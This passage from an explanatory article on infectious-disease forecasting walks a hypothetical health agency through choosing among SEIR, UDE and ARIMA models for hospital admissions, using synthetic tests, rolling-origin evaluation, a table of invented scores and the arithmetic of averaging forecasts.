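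An earlier version, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), states two conditions under which the trap is possible: the true process is not among the candidate models, and models other than the true one can lead to the best policy. Both are common in practice. How often the trap occurs is unknown, because these examples were built to show that it can. Boettiger's remedies are to consider a wider range of models, to look for policies that work acceptably under all of them, and sometimes to try an action that is not optimal under any of them. In the simplified example, letting the stock grow to 50 would show immediately that Model 2 is wrong, since it predicts growth of about 4.7 there and the true growth is 10. Such experiments are much riskier in an epidemic than in a fishery.

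### How a health agency could choose among three models

Imagine a regional health agency that wants to forecast hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead so that it can plan staffing. It has archived data from three winters and three candidate models: an SEIR model with a changing transmission rate, a UDE and a tuned ARIMA model. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before running anything, write down the decision, the horizons, the main score, the baselines and the rules for excluding faulty data.
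2. Fit the SEIR model and the UDE to series simulated from their own equations. If a model fails, the program is faulty, the fitting method is poor or the data cannot determine the parameters. Success says little about real admissions.
3. Test all three on semi-synthetic outbreaks with reporting delays and sudden changes in contacts, from generators that match none of them. Repair or drop a model if its training often fails or its intervals are regularly too narrow. The order of the remaining models carries little weight.
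4. Run a rolling-origin evaluation on each winter with the data as they stood at the time, and train the UDE from several random starts. Drop a model that loses to the baselines in most winters.
5. Repeat the evaluation with other training windows and in neighbouring regions, and look separately at growth, peak and decline.
6. Run the chosen forecast alongside the current method for a season before relying on it.

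The synthetic tests can also suggest what to look for in tests on real data. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, mechanistic models performed better relative to statistical ones at a 14-day horizon than at a 7-day horizon. The agency could check whether the same is true of its SEIR model in real winters.

Suppose all three models pass the synthetic tests and the real evaluation gives these invented results, with WIS relative to the last-value baseline:

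| | Winter 1 | Winter 2 | Winter 3 | Geometric mean | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 82% |
| UDE | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.60 | 0.97 | 58% |
| ARIMA | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 87% |
| Average of SEIR and ARIMA | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 88% |

Based on the first winter alone, the agency would have chosen the UDE. Over three winters, the UDE is barely better than the baseline on average, and its narrow intervals would leave hospitals unprepared. The SEIR and ARIMA models are tied, and three winters are too few to tell which is better, so combining them is a reasonable choice.

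Whether a combination helps depends on how good the models are and how similar their errors are. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has the standard deviation

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If the errors of two models each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.5, the error of the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of 8.7. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 9.7, so averaging two models that make the same mistakes gains little. The PINN and the mechanistic model in London both assumed a constant transmission rate, and averaging them could not have corrected that. If the second model's standard deviation is 25 and the correlation is 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 15.6, which is much worse than the first model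 alone.

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compares the FluSight ensemble with betting markets on the number of US flu admissions in early 2026. The ensemble forecast admissions better on all three scores. On two of them, adding the markets to the ensemble was useless, because the best mixture of the two gave the markets no weight.

The agency should combine models when each usually beats the baseline, they rest on different assumptions, and none is clearly ahead. With only a few winters of data, equal weights are the safer choice. If one model wins by a wide margin in every winter and region, the agency can use that one alone.

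If the agency later wants to know whether closing schools would reduce admissions, it cannot rely on the combined forecast. ARIMA cannot represent a closure that is absent from its data, and the SEIR model's good scores came from winters when the schools stayed open. The agency would have to run several mechanistic models with different assumptions about contacts and immunity, and use evidence from past closures to judge which assumptions are plausible.
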